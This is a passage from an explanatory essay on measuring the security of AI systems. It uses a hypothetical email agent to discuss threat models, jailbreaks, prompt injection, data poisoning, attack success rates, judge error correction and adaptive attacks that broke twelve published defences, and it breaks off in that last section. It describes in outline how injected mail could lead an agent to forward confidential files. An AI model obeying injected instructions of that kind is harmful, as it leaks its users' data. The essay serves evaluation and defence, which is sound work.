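# Security metrics and verification checkpoints for AI systems: what can be measured and what cannot

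## What does it mean to measure the security of an AI system?

An AI system is secure to the extent that it does what its owner intends, and prevents others from gaining the owner's data and powers, even when someone is trying to make it fail. Security differs from reliability because it assumes an opponent. A security metric is a rule that assigns a number or rank to a security property, so that people can compare different systems or track one system over time. Developers use such metrics to decide what to fix, buyers to choose between products, and regulators to decide what to allow. People who write roadmaps for building or deploying AI also need them for checkpoints, where someone has to test a security claim before work continues.

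Computer scientists were looking for good security metrics long before language models existed. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) found no widely accepted definition of the term, and noted that American research bodies had listed the problem as a hard one in 1999, 2005, 2011 and 2015. AI has reopened the problem, and the agenda for *Securing AI Systems*, a two-day National Academies meeting in Washington in April 2026, included one session on defining AI security and another on metrics, leaderboards and red-teaming (attacks that testers stage to find weaknesses).

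### An email agent and its attackers

A company might buy a language model, fine-tune it (train it further) on several years of company mail, and connect it to the mail server. The resulting agent reads incoming messages and can send and delete mail without anyone's approval.

The company has several assets at stake. The mailboxes hold contracts and salary details. The agent can write to customers in the company's name and destroy the archive. The fine-tuned model is also an asset, because it cost money to make and may have memorised parts of the mail the company trained it on.

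A threat model describes what the company is protecting, from whom, and what access, knowledge and resources it assumes the attacker has. In one threat model for the agent, the attacker is a stranger who can only send mail to a public address. In another, the attacker is a bored employee who can talk to the agent directly, and in a third, it is a criminal group that has bought the same base model and practises on it in private. The agent may be secure against the stranger but not against the criminals, so "the agent is secure" has no definite meaning until somebody names the attacker.

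Four attacks come up again and again:

- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, as when the employee talks the agent into showing him a colleague's mail.
- Prompt injection consists of instructions that a third party places in material the system reads, so that it acts against its user's wishes. For an agent that reads mail from strangers this is the obvious worry.
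- Data poisoning is the planting of harmful examples in training data, here in the mail archive before fine-tuning.
- Theft of model weights is the copying of the learned parameters, which, as RAND puts it in a study of how to protect them, encode a model's core capabilities.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both possible because attackers can construct inputs that produce results of their own choosing (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

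### Model, system, organisation

People use "the security of the AI" to refer to at least three different things, and a metric for one can be useless for assessing the others.

| Object | In the example | A number someone might report | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The purchased network after fine-tuning | Share of test jailbreaks that it resists | What the agent has permission to do |
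| Deployed system | The model with its mail server, filters, permissions and approval steps | Share of hostile test messages that end in a wrongly sent or deleted mail | Routes that avoid the agent, such as a stolen administrator password |
| Organisation | The staff, the suppliers and their routines | Hours between an alarm and the withdrawal of the agent's access | Attacks that set off no alarm |

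Suppose the vendor reports that the base model resisted 98 of 100 jailbreaks, but the company using it has since retrained the model and let it send email. The figure no longer measures the security of the system the company runs. A system can also be more secure than tests of its model alone suggest. If the surrounding software blocks all outside addresses, even a model that obeys every injected instruction cannot email a contract to a stranger, although it can still delete the archive.

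The older literature makes similar distinctions. *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (Longueira-Romero, Iglesias and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common classification divides metrics into organisational, technical and operational. It also gives the example of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer products. The standard's seven assurance levels grade the rigour of the evaluation, but people easily mistake them for grades of the product's security. A product at the top level has gone through more testing but is not necessarily more secure than one at a lower level.

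Today's benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, not how secure the systems themselves are, according to Gary McGraw, cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, as reported in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026). A model may be very good at finding flaws in other people's code and still forward a contract because an email contains an instruction to do so. Goldman, writing shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the industry with its skill at finding unknown software flaws, notes that such models can find weaknesses in AI systems too. A high score on security tasks therefore belongs in the email agent's threat model, because an attacker may have a model with that skill, but it is not evidence about the agent's defences.

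In the abstract of his talk *No Security Meter for AI*, McGraw (2026) also calls security an emergent property of a system, which would mean that inspecting the model alone cannot determine whether the system is secure. (His institute, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, had used the same title for a report in May 2026.) The table above gives some reason to agree with him, because whether an injected instruction does harm depends on permissions outside the model.

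### Why security is harder to measure than speed or accuracy

Accuracy is an average. If D is the distribution of mail the company ordinarily receives, and c(x) is 1 when the agent handles message x correctly and 0 otherwise, then the agent's accuracy is the expected value of c(x) for x drawn from D. A few thousand random messages from D are enough to estimate it well. Speed is also an average over D, with c(x) replaced by the number of seconds the agent takes to handle x.

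The security question is instead whether A, the set of all messages the attacker can send, contains any x that makes the agent do harm. The attacker does not have to draw from D. Suppose that one ordinary message in a million happens to be worded in a way that makes the agent forward a confidential file. A test on 10,000 random messages has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a message, so the tester will almost certainly report a perfect score. An attacker who has found the wording can use it every day, and one use may be enough, because a competitor only needs to read the contract once.

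Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. If the company hires testers for a week and they fail to break in, the agent may be hard to attack, or the testers may have been weak, tired or unlucky. The attack success rate, the share of attack goals that testers judge the attackers to have achieved, is ambiguous for the same reason. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told the Washington meeting Goldman attended that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. If he is right, a week without a break-in could never show that the agent had no remaining weaknesses.

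Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had made a more general case against security metrics twenty years earlier. He spoke in a debate titled "Resolved: Metrics Are Too Hard" at the first MetriCon, a 2006 workshop on security metrics. According to the summary published by USENIX, an association of computing researchers, he argued from the brittleness of software. Testers can rate a safe by how long it resists a burglar, but Bellovin held that they cannot do this for software, because any program, including a security program, may contain a flaw that lets a single well-placed attack break the whole layer. Adding layers helps less than one would hope if the attacker can work on each one separately. The total effort is then the sum of the efforts, w₁ + w₂ + w₃, but the defender needs something closer to the product. If each of three layers takes 100 attempts to break,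 the sum is 300 attempts and the product is a million. Bellovin allowed that one could estimate the probability that a program has flaws, but he thought measures of strength were out of reach for the foreseeable future.

How far Bellovin's argument applies to the email agent depends on whether the attacker can take the layers one at a time. Criminals who bought the same base model can practice attacks on their own copy, which is the situation Bellovin feared, though they do not have the company's fine-tuned version or its mail filter. An attacker who sees only whether the whole theft worked has to pass every layer in a single attempt. The small probabilities then multiply, provided the layers fail independently, but two language models that read the same message, one as filter and one as agent, may well fail together. Bellovin's conclusion therefore looks too sweeping as a law, but his sum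 is the safer assumption for a buyer who has no evidence that the layers fail independently.

Measures of strength do exist in one part of computing, cryptography. Pendleton and colleagues credit it with great success in measuring the concrete security of its building blocks, but say that the understanding of whole systems lags far behind. That success depends on limiting the question, since the mathematics assumes that the secret key stays secret and leaves leaked keys for others to deal with. A company that runs an email agent has to deal with leaks itself.

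Bellovin argued from how software breaks, while Vilhelm Verendel reviewed past attempts to measure security. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) classifies a large part of the work published between 1981 and 2008 by what it tried to quantify, what it assumed, and how it was validated. Verendel found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", because researchers had borrowed assumptions from economics and reliability theory and had seldom compared their numbers with what happened to real systems. "Weak" here means untested rather than false. A reply on the Shostack + Friends security blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), objected that the word "security" is too broad. It argued that health can't be correctly represented as a quantity either, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured. That seems a fair response to the search for one overall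 number, but it doesn't address the missing validation. Measures of individual aspects of security would still need to be checked against what happens to real systems, as thermometer readings were checked against how patients fared.

### Herley's argument, and a test of its premises

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) proves that failed attacks cannot show that a system is secure. The proof assumes that protection must last indefinitely and that we recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. Let Y be the set of all email agents that will avoid bad outcomes. An agent that leaks a file is outside Y, but a year without a leak doesn't show that an agent is in Y, because it may leak tomorrow. Since no observation can ever show that an agent belongs to Y, Herley calls such a set untestable.

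The claim that no email agent is secure without a filter on incoming mail can be written as Y ⊂ X, where Y is the set of secure agents and X is the set of agents with filters. Refuting it would require a secure agent that has no filter, but no one can observe that an agent is secure. The claim is therefore unfalsifiable, as is every other claim that a measure is necessary for security. The claim that a filter is sufficient (X ⊂ Y) can be falsified, because one successful attack on a filtered agent refutes it.

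As a result, evidence can justify adding a countermeasure but never removing one, so the list of required measures grows and nobody can rank the measures on it. Herley's examples come from passwords. Someone who followed the advice to use a different password for each of 100 accounts, each with 40 random bits, would have to memorise 4,525 bits. He adds that his own six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer had lasted fifteen years without incident.

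He also argues that the obvious ways around this problem fail. Defining security as meeting a list of goals makes it testable, but an attacker can then do harm in a way the list doesn't cover while the system still counts as secure. A proof that bad outcomes are impossible rests on assumptions about the attacker. If it wrongly assumes that the attacker can't do something, the first successful attack will reveal the error, but no observation can reveal that it wrongly assumes the attacker can do something. The weaker claim that a measure "improves" security is also hard to refute. If users with the measure fare no better than users without it, its defenders can still say that it matters only when the main defence fails, that attackers have so far found an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare for the difference to show. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, a proper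 comparison would take millions of users and several years.

The premise about time is easier to attack. A vendor can promise that no outsider will get the agent to forward an attachment during the next twelve months. That promise concerns the future, but by the end of the year it will have been either kept or broken. Herley grants that a stated interval removes the difficulty, but he also writes that a definition of security that leaves out the future would defeat the purpose. He gives too little attention to claims with a deadline, which insurance contracts rely on. The problem with a deadline is that the buyer needs the answer at the start of the year and gets it only at the end. To use last year's record for next year's decision, the buyer has to assume that attackers will keep behaving as they did.

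We don't always recognise bad outcomes. A company will soon notice a deleted archive, but if a thief copies a mailbox or a set of weights, the original stays in place and the company may never find out. Pendleton and colleagues allow for this in their notation. Each computer i has a true state sᵢ(t), which is 1 if an attacker has compromised it at time t and 0 if not, and the defender sees only an observation oᵢ(t), which may differ from the true state. If the defender can miss a compromise, even refuting a claim of security becomes harder, because the breach that would refute it may go unseen.

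Herley shows that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary, but his text leaves room for a deduction to refute it, for people who accept the deduction's assumptions. For example, an agent without permission to send mail cannot forward a contract, whether or not it has a filter. Anyone who trusts the permission system must therefore give up the claim that a filter is necessary to prevent forwarding. This is important for AI systems because the most dependable protections often remove a capability.

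Not all security claims are unfalsifiable. Herley exempts claims of sufficiency, and claims of improvement that state their conditions and predicted outcome. "This filter makes our agent safer" is too vague to test. A more useful claim is "Against strangers who can only send mail, agents with this filter will wrongly forward fewer files over six months than agents without it." It is worth testing because it could be wrong.

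### What an imperfect metric is good for

At the 2006 debate, Andrew Jaquith argued for metrics that people could gather cheaply and consistently, each with a number, a unit and a context. He conceded that measurement without models would not be enough in the end, but according to the USENIX summary he said, "let's get started measuring something, for Heaven's sake". Many later authors have taken a similar approach. Pendleton and colleagues describe a modest practical use for metrics, which is to compare two systems, or this year with last year. A company choosing between two models for its email agent needs to know which is worse under its own threat model, not the true probability of a breach. A flawed test may rank the models correctly even if both scores greatly overstate their security.

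Password research has a metric that works fairly well. Parameterised guessability is the number of guesses an attacker using a particular cracking program needs to recover a password. The definition includes the threat model, so nobody can report the number without specifying it. Pendleton and colleagues count this metric among the few well-understood ones, but they advise defenders who are unsure of the attacker to try several cracking programs, since different programs give different results. They are warier of the attack surface, which measures the number and severity of the ways into a system. Uninstalling a security program reduces the attack surface but may make the machine less secure.

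An explicit metric also lets other people find its mistakes. In 2019 the maintainers of a public catalogue of software weaknesses published a formula for ranking the 25 most dangerous, which multiplied how often a weakness occurs by how severe its consequences are. In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) recomputed the ranking for every possible list length. It never differed by more than three entries from a ranking by frequency alone, and only one of the ten most severe weaknesses reached the top 20. Frequency dominated the product because a few weaknesses are far more common than the rest, while severity scores lie close together. They took the logarithm of the frequency twice, which narrowed the differences in frequency enough for severity to affect the ranking. They could not have checked an expert panel's unexplained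 list in this way. The correction made the formula work as its designers had said it did, but it does not show whether programmers who follow the new list suffer fewer break-ins, which is the question Verendel would ask.

Even defenders of security metrics make limited claims for them. A NIST report lists choosing products and removing flaws during development among the uses of security metrics, but notes that there was relatively little evidence of metrics that had proved useful in practice. Julisch (2009), in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, requires a security metric to be valid, accurate and precise, and distinguishes it from measures of risk. Longueira-Romero and colleagues started with 531 published metrics and kept 169 that might suit embedded devices. More than three quarters of those concern only software, including counts of lines of code. They also report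 that Reijo Savola distilled 19 quality criteria with the help of 141 security experts and found no metric that could meet them all, and therefore none that measures security as a whole. Bellovin's later paper with Stolfo and Evans, *Measuring Security*, identifies the fundamental challenge as the assumptions and abstractions that every metric requires. That is a reason to print the assumptions beside the number, but the company still has to choose a model.

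### Four kinds of evidence

The company can collect four sorts of evidence about its agent, and they fail in different places.

Test results come from attacking the agent, or a copy of it, and counting the outcomes. Only they show directly how the agent behaves under attack. They can show that the agent is insecure but are weak evidence that it is secure, for the reasons Herley gives.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. The company might prove that the software around the model never sends a message to an outside address without a human signature. It could hardly prove that the model never misreads an email, because no one has precisely defined a misreading.

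Records of origin document where the base model and the mail used to fine-tune it came from, and who altered them along the way. These records help assess the risk of poisoning and of tampering by a supplier. A model with complete records can still be compromised, because an archive with a fully documented history can contain a poisoned message.

Records of practice describe the organisation, including who can change the agent's permissions, how fast staff patch the mail server, and what they did at the last alarm. A log showing that staff cut off the agent's access within two hours of an alarm one night in March is good evidence that they respond quickly, but it doesn't show whether there was a theft in February that set off no alarm.

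## What does an attack success rate measure?

Red-team tests usually produce an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model. If testers pursue 100 goals against the email agent, such as getting it to forward the salary list, and the judge counts two as achieved, the ASR is 2 per cent. A vendor may prefer to report the attack resistance rate, which is one minus the ASR, or 98 per cent in this example.

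"Attack success rate" (ASR) is a slightly misleading name, because the rate counts goals rather than attacks. A tester who sends 50 messages to get a salary list and succeeds with the last one will often record one goal achieved, not one success in 50. ASR@N is the share of goals achieved within N attempts per goal. "ASR" alone often means one attempt per goal, but many authors use it for something else, which causes much of the confusion about these rates.

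### The quantity behind the number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asks when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. Suppose that in a medical trial, 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the old one. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat these figures as estimates of a quantity they cannot observe directly, called the estimand. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, the two figures would estimate different things, and adding more patients would not make the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues think that red-team studies regularly make this mistake.

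They define the estimand of a jailbreak test by three components:

- The success criterion is a rule that says, for any request and response, whether the response is the harm in question.
- The goal distribution says which goals matter and how much weight each one gets.
- The conditions cover the attacker's access, information and resources.

The true attack success rate, a, is then the probability that an attacker under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution. The rate also depends on how the testers combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. For the email agent, success might mean that an attachment left the company without an employee asking for it. The goals might be the files a competitor would want, and the attacker might be a stranger who can send ten messages.

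Testers cannot measure the estimand directly, so they replace the goal distribution with a list of goals and the success criterion with a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each reported rate is a good estimate of its estimand. A larger sample only reduces random error, so it doesn't help meet either requirement.

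A poor list of goals is enough to make an attack success rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that another team had written as violations of AI providers' usage policies. Some in the "adult content" category asked for things like tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, with seven borderline. The other team had reported success rates of 31 to 52 per cent on these requests with no attack at all, but a model could answer some of them without breaking the policy. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a model answers 70 per cent of the requests about crime and 40 per cent of those about hate speech, the crime requests may have been milder.

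### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' clearest example of a failure of coherence is a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own new method and 0.31 for an established one. For the established method, the researchers generated one response per goal. For their own, they generated 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge to assess. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking with the scoring model instead of the judge lowered the rate only modestly. The 0.89 is therefore, in effect, the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which the only response did.

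The choice of counting rule can greatly change the score. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01 and N = 392, this is about 98 per cent. A method that works once in a hundred tries would thus score 0.98 if any success in 392 attempts counts, while one that works three times in ten would score 0.30 if each goal gets only one attempt. Readers cannot tell from the published figures which method is better.

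Chouldechova and colleagues reran the new method's side of the experiment, taking 49 responses per goal at every setting. The one-response rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the share of goals with at least one success rose steadily as the output became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many goals but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. The average hardly changed, but even a small chance per response makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely. They also sent the 160 unaltered requests described above to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and at least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the other team's study had scored 88 per cent on that model with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point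 gap means little, but a new method should at least do better than repeating the unaltered request.

These old models are far behind those now in use, so the rates can't be used to judge current systems. The point about method still applies to any system whose answers vary from one run to the next.

A made-up example shows how much the counting rule alone can change the result. Suppose an attacker has three goals against the email agent, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of achieving the first, a 1 per cent chance of achieving the second and no chance of achieving the third.

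| Counting rule | Expected rate over the three goals |
|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | 17% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 54% |
| At least one success in 392 attempts | 66% |
| Success in ten attempts out of ten | 0.03% |

Each row is a reasonable measure, and which one is most relevant depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants to steal one contract needs only one success, so the second or third row is the one to use. The last row is more relevant for a fraudster who needs the agent to misbehave every day.

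Even an accurately reported one-attempt success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports tests of two automated attacks on a GPT-5 agent, over 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The average success rates were almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.7 per cent. Over four independent runs, however, the first attack succeeded at least once on about 14 per cent of the pairings and the second on 30 per cent. The first attack worked fairly reliably on a few pairings and the second worked occasionally on many, a difference that a buyer who saw only the averages would miss.

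Two further choices change what an attack success rate measures, and reports often omit them. Testers may score an attack on the same goals they used to develop it, which usually produces a higher rate, or on new ones. They may also require a single attack for all goals or allow a different one for each. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers use the term "Top-1" for several of these combinations, so readers can't tell from the term alone which one a report used.

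### The judge

Hofer and colleagues could tell whether an attack had succeeded by inspecting the system afterwards to see if the agent had sent the mail. This is an advantage of testing agents, because a jailbreak test usually produces text, and someone has to decide whether that text is harmful.

Researchers often leave that decision to a tool they did not design. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The study then had eight automated judges from this literature each rate the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model.

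The choice of judge could also reverse the ranking. The widely used HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4 per cent and Llama 3 at 1.9, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5 and 7.7. Wan's own labels showed almost no difference (4.2 and 5.0). The classifier had missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which was given only the responses, had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels come from one person, so these results illustrate what can go wrong more than they show how often it does. The scoring threshold matters too. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3.

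Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of judge errors into a formula. For one attempt per goal,

E(ASR) = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

Here E(ASR) is the average rate testers would report over many repeats of the test, and a is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge correctly counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The first term is the contribution from real successes, and the second is the contribution from failed attacks.

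Suppose two systems have the same true rate, a = 0.5. On the first system's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. On the second system's responses, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the time on both. A report could therefore state the judge's accuracy correctly and still show a 14-point difference between two equally vulnerable systems.

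In practice, a judge's error rates differ between the systems being attacked. Hofer and colleagues had a language model score the agent's first response, then compared its verdicts with the actual outcomes. The judge identified every successful attack, but only 52.3 per cent of the attacks it labelled successful on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had worked, and only 29.4 per cent of those on GPT-5. Together with the accuracy figures they report, this implies that the judge counted more than 95 per cent of the failed attacks on Qwen3-4B as successes and about 15 per cent of those on GPT-5. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where changing the judge reversed the order of two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent.

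False positives distort the measured rate most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the TPR 0.90 and the FPR 0.05, the expected measured rate is 5.9 per cent, and most of that comes from false positives. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose the email agent never does anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its responses, independently each time. After 392 attempts at a goal, the chance of at least one reported success is again 98 per cent.

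Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five kinds of attack, and concluded that an attack based on taking very many samples owed much of its reported success to the judge's false positives. They also found that automated judges did on average only slightly better than chance. However, the team sent a response for labelling only if another automated judge had already called it harmful, and it balanced harmful and harmless cases when it measured accuracy. This removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges are therefore poor at telling real successes from apparent ones, but they don't necessarily misjudge half of all responses.

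A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned "harmful" every time in a series of evaluations. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. With the judge's temperature at zero, the drop disappeared, so the judge's inconsistency had caused it. In the most extreme case, with ten evaluations, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered an attack's success rate from 86 to 32 per cent. Their evaluation set was small and the sizes are rough, but the order of the attacks held up.

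### Correcting for the judge

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for the second, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models used as judges. People label a calibration sample, and the testers use it to estimate TPR and FPR. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration.

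Lee and colleagues calculate that with a true positive rate of 0.90, a false positive rate of 0.30 and a reported rate of 30 per cent, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide takes about 200 labelled examples, however large the test is. The corrected rate in this example is zero, because false positives alone would account for the whole 30 per cent.

Calibrating the judge on one system and reusing the result for the next can make a comparison less accurate. In the example above, correcting the first system with the second system's error rates gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026) analyses this problem in general in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The error from a mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J, where J = TPR − FPR, so it is larger when the judge is weak. In a trial of two models on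 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A shared correction made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The trial concerned right and wrong answers rather than attacks, but the algebra is the same. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

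### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

An attacker with a script can try thousands of times, and testers can rarely afford to do that for every goal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the success rate at a large number of attempts from a small one. Their starting point is that goals differ in difficulty. If the chance per attempt at goal i is θᵢ, that goal survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θᵢ)^N. They assume that the θᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, alpha and beta. Averaged over that distribution, the share of goals still standing after many attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−alpha). Comparing a small budget n with a large one N then gives

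ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^alpha.

The testers make n attempts at every goal, count the successes for each, and choose the alpha and beta that best fit the counts. If 20 per cent of goals have fallen after 100 attempts and alpha is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1^0.4, or about 68 per cent. The same 20 per cent would become 43 per cent with an alpha of 0.15 and 92 per cent with an alpha of 1. A small alpha means that many goals have a chance very close to zero, and these hold out for a long time. (A remark by Feng and colleagues that a small alpha makes the risk grow quickly contradicts their own formula.)

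The formula can also give the number of attempts needed for a chosen success rate. If attacks reach 20 per cent of the goals after 100 attempts and alpha is 0.4, reaching 95 per cent would take about 102,000 attempts. A company could compare that figure with the number of messages its mail server would accept from strangers before someone noticed.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to measure the actual success rates. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points when predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline; the introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same result. The baseline treats each goal's observed success rate as its true rate, so it predicts that a goal with no successes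 in 100 attempts will never succeed. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate at 15.

These predictions assume that attempts at a goal are independent, which fails when attackers learn from each refusal and revise what they send. They also assume a fixed set of goals. Alpha describes one set of goals under one attack and one judge, so a company with different secrets would need a new estimate. The Beta curve must also fit, and it passed the team's statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. The curve implies that attackers eventually achieve every goal. If some goals are impossible, for example because the agent has no permission to send attachments, the success rate levels off below 100 per cent. Feng and colleagues give a variant of the formula for that case. They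 report that their remaining errors are more often underestimates of the risk than overestimates.

The "actual" rate at 1,000 attempts is calculated from an automated judge's verdicts, and false positives accumulate over repeated attempts just as successes do. An error of 1.66 points therefore shows that the method predicts the judge's verdicts well. How well it predicts real harm depends on the judge's false positive rate, and the finding of Schwinn and colleagues gives reason to check that rate before relying on the forecast.

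### What zero successes show

Testers sometimes find no successful attacks. Failed attacks cannot prove a system secure, according to Herley's argument in the previous section, but they can put an upper limit on the success rate if the trials are independent and resemble the attacks of interest.

Suppose 300 independent trials against the email agent all fail. If each had a chance p of success, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 per cent for p = 1 per cent. The testers can therefore rule out success rates above roughly 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

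An agent that passes the company's test may still have too high an attack success rate. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the agent has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and so of passing. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against the same agent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

The standard margin of error is useless here because it shrinks to zero when the observed rate is zero. Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays valid for rates near 0 and 1. For no successes in 300 trials, its upper limit is about 1.3 per cent, slightly higher than the figure above because the interval is two-sided. For the vendor's two successes in 100 trials, the interval is wide, running from about 0.6 to 7 per cent.

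The calculation assumes independent trials, and 300 rewordings of one message are not independent. One attempt at each of 300 goals puts an upper limit on the average success rate across similar goals, but the attacker could still succeed every time at a rare goal. The limit must also be raised if the judge misses successes. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes that Wan had labelled by hand, and correcting for that miss rate would raise a limit of 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent.

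### What a report has to state

A buyer can use a success rate only if the report gives enough detail to work out what quantity the rate estimates and to judge its error. Chouldechova et al., Wan et al., and Monteuuis et al. each recommend reporting some of the details below, and the rest follow from the arithmetic above.

- The report should identify the system tested, including the model version and, for an agent, its filters and permissions.
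- It should define success in words, and say whether complying with the request is enough or the result must be capable of doing harm.
- It should describe the goals and how the testers chose them, ideally with the full list.
- It should set out the attacker's access and knowledge, whether the attacker could revise attacks during the test, and whether the testers developed the attacks on the same goals.
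- It should give the number of attempts per goal and the rule for combining them.
- It should name the judge, with its version, instructions, threshold and temperature, and give its error rates on a human-labelled sample for each system compared.
- It should print the raw counts and a confidence interval beside the percentage, and keep the result of every attempt, because nobody can recompute ASR@1 from a file that records only which goals fell.

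A usable result for the email agent might read: "Testers could send mail only from outside and could revise their messages. They made up to ten attempts at each of 200 goals on the attached list and achieved six. We counted a goal as achieved when the server log showed the named file being sent to an outside address. The success rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 6.4 per cent." This is longer than "98 per cent secure", but another company could repeat the test and check whether the result still holds.

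## Can robustness be measured when attackers adapt?

Robustness is how far a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. A static test replays fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how the system handles an attacker who adapts. Suppose the vendor took the 100 jailbreaks in its test from a published list. An attacker can read the same list, skip everything on it, and keep rewriting his own message until the email agent obeys. An adaptive test includes this kind of attack by letting the attacker revise the attacks in response to the system.

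A fixed list of attacks also becomes less informative over time, because developers have had time to train newer models on attacks that worked on earlier ones. A model that resists the whole list gets the same score whether it is hard to attack in general or its developers trained it on that list.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

Researchers who work on image classifiers learned years ago that defences must be tested against attackers who adapt, because variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who work on language models have forgotten this lesson. Most developers tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks run with little computing power. The team attacked 12 published defences, adapting its method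 to each one. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

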